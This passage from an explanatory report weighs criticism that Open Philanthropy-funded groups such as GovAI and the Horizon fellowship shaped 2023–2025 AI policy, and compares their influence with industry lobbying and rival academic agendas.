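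| Open Philanthropy | It effectively created Horizon, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic | It took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, and money does not motivate its work |
| RAND | It took Open Philanthropy's money while senior staff promoted licensing | Strict rules stop funders from influencing its analysis |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Nearly all its funding came from Open Philanthropy | It chooses its own research and recommendations, and some staff emphasise present harms |
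| Center for a New American Security | It had several Open Philanthropy grants, one specifically for Scharre's work | It takes no institutional positions and has many sources of funding |

Two critics thought the arrangement was improper. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, called for full disclosure of who paid the fellows. Open Philanthropy had told applicants on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation". Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional fellows.

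The evidence on screening is mixed. According to a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Horizon had removed this language from its website by the time of the article.

Politico documented the fellows' access better than their influence. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions, but declined to say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. The reporters focused on fellows in powerful offices and did not count how many other people advised those senators on AI, so readers cannot tell what share of the advice came from the network. One of Wei's interviewees thought that extra technical expertise in Congress sometimes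 makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely.

According to the article, Jeff Alstott of RAND also sent a licensing proposal to members of a rival philanthropic network in April 2023, saying he had already shown it to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet because, according to RAND, it was not yet final. Congress was therefore hearing about licensing from a group that Open Philanthropy funded before either OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or GovAI's researchers made a public case for it. Altman called for licensing in the Senate a month after Alstott sent the proposal, and *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared nearly three months after he sent it.

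Later articles added some new critics but reused old evidence. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Senator Cory Booker complained that the technology industry often lacks America's diversity. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats Stretton's 2023 criticism word for word. Counting the articles on Horizon can therefore overstate how much independent evidence there is.

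### Later accusations from officials and investors

The critics in Politico's 2023 reporting mostly wanted stronger rules on present harms such as bias and misinformation, but by 2025 some of the loudest accusations came from people who wanted fewer rules. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a former technology investor who was then President Donald Trump's AI adviser, blamed a funded network of "doomers" for hostility to AI. One of Fortune's sources called Open Philanthropy the largest donor "by far". Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work supports scientific progress, that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of AI's risks, and that the work it funds is nonpartisan.

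Sacks also accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported an exemption for smaller firms in California's AI law. His answer weakens the accusation as it applies to that law, because a company that wants to burden its smaller competitors has little reason to exempt them.

The accusers had their own interests. Wei and colleagues had already questioned whether some claims about regulatory capture were sincere, because the companies making them stood to gain. Their examples include evidence given to the House of Lords in 2023 by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The accusations could be true even if they were commercially motivated, but Sacks and the firm offered no new evidence about GovAI.

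The technology industry has since spent large sums too. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies the industry favours. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article citing official election filings, reports that one part of the fund spent more than $4.4 million opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. That amount is over 70% of GovAI's total spending in 2024.

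### The charges and the replies

The best-supported criticism is that a few funders shaped the field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also advises other donors, so its judgement affects more than its own grants. It responds that the field needs more money, and estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. That may be a good reason for other donors to give, but it does not address the concern that one donor had so much influence over early research.

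Donors who care more about inequality, culture and public control of technology have since organised. In 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations had joined Omidyar Network and others in Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition. The coalition makes it harder for one funder to dominate, but it formed too late to affect the papers of 2023.

Critics also object that the same people signed many of the papers, which made it look as though many separate experts agreed. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that people in Open Philanthropy's network were "so homogenous in their ideology" that they coordinated better than their critics. But repeat authors did not always agree. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who signed three of the cross-sector papers, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked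 like "picking winners". A month later, several of his past co-authors published an argument for considering licensing.

The usual explanation for the overlap is that experts were scarce. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that government offices would ideally have their own permanent specialists, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them. How scarce the experts were depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argue that it conflicts with how many people in the field talk. Under that definition, people who study discrimination by hiring software are also safety researchers, so governments in 2023 had many more experts to choose from. Scarcity is a good defence of the overlap in a paper on testing models for hacking skills,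 but a poor reason to have the same people decide which AI problems matter most.

The network also had an advantage because its members could define "frontier AI" before most other groups had a proposal, and officials working quickly had reason to use an existing definition. However, GovAI and the labs published the cross-sector papers openly, so anyone could criticise them, and governments later changed the definition. Open publication helps most when critics have the time and staff to respond and can get attention. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis in which 67% of the people *The New York Times* quoted on AI represented technology companies, while 6% came from civil society. Company executives benefited more from that imbalance than think-tank researchers did.

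Critics also accuse the network of distracting governments from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this charge into claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate public debate, and lets companies shift attention to the future. For each claim, critics must show that the effect occurs and that talk of existential risk causes it. Executives are prominent in AI debates, for example, but so are other people, and companies commonly argue for self-regulation in industries where nobody discusses extinction.

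A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest, in which case time spent on one problem would leave less for others. But the Senate did discuss other subjects, and the hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses included one on election deepfakes.

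Access to frontier labs helped GovAI's researchers learn what the companies were building and may have made their proposals more practical. It also made the researchers dependent on the labs, because a lab can stop cooperating with an outside researcher whose conclusions it dislikes. Wei and colleagues report a related worry that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have more of the relevant data. Wei and colleagues also accept that industry participation is inevitable and often useful, since regulators need to know how the technology works.

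People disagree most about who would gain from licensing. Raji argued that only a few companies could meet the requirements, so licences would entrench existing monopolies. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the economist Robin Hanson said many effective altruists think a smaller number of closely watched companies would be safer, so they are not keen to reduce concentration in the industry. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would cost large companies money without affecting start-ups whose models are less dangerous. Levine is right about firms that never build a frontier model, but Raji's objection still applies to those that want to start building one.

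*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also casts doubt on the idea that companies wanted licences to keep out competitors. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for new rules for that purpose, although large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage. It predicts that many other groups would also pressure a regulator, including doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies.

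The best argument against the charge that GovAI had outsized influence is how much the companies themselves lobbied. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members were with industry. These figures make it unlikely that GovAI had the most influence in either place. But GovAI and the companies were not always on opposite sides, since lab employees wrote several of the papers with GovAI's researchers.

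### A rival agenda as a test

If GovAI's network had shut out other experts, people with a different agenda should have struggled to reach governments. One way to test this is to look at Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who have often questioned claims about extreme risks and were less willing than many people around GovAI to restrict who may build or release powerful models.

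In 2024 all three, with many co-authors, published a paper on models whose weights anyone can download. They argued that regulators should consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools, such as a search engine. If instructions for making a weapon are easy to find online, a chatbot that repeats them adds little danger. They found that existing studies were not enough to assess marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency used this approach in a report that advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them at that stage.

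In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's effects to spread slowly because people and organisations take time to change. They favour an approach close to the opposite of licensing, which is to make society resilient to misuse rather than try to keep powerful models in a few hands. One of their reasons is that such control concentrates power.

Governments read these scholars' work and also gave them official roles. Bommasani, like Anderljung, was a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice. He was also a lead writer of the expert report that preceded California's SB 53, and Raji was among the report's other authors. So by 2024 and 2025, GovAI's circle did not control access to government.

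The two groups had some connections. A position paper from Stanford, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), thanks Kapoor and Narayanan for shaping its author's views, along with Miles Brundage, Jack Clark, Helen Toner and Ajeya Cotra, all of whom had worked with GovAI or signed cross-sector papers. The rival agenda also has ties to industry, including through Bommasani's co-authors on his 2024 article. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* says that most computer science professors have at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

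The test covers only part of the question, because Stanford and Princeton are rich, famous universities whose scholars can usually get a meeting with officials. Their success is little evidence that unions or civil rights groups can do the same. Those groups did have some access. Raji attended a Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and later that month the American Civil Liberties Union and others briefed Booker and congressional staff on harms from existing systems. Campos and Schiff add that government strategies on AI very often include long passages on ethics.

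Being consulted does not guarantee much influence over the rules. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice weakened its human rights protections until they were optional, despite wide consultation.
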